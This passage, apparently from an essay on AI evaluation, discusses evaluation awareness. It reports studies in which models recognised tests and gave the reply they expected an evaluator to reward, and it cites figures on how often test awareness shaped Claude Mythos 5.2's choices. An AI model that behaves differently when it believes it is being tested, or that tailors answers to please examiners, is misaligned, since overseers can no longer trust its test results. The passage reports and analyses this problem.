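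It also makes good test results harder to trust. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised the experiment as a test and chose the users' preference because they expected an evaluator to reward it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post by a forum user, collects Anthropic's own figures on how often its models do something similar. The company used tools that read a model's internal states and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic does not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

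This gap between maximal and typical performance affects tests of honesty and sycophancy most, because a model can do well on them by giving the reply an examiner would like. It affects forecasting tests much less, because a model that recognises the test still has to predict what will happen next month.
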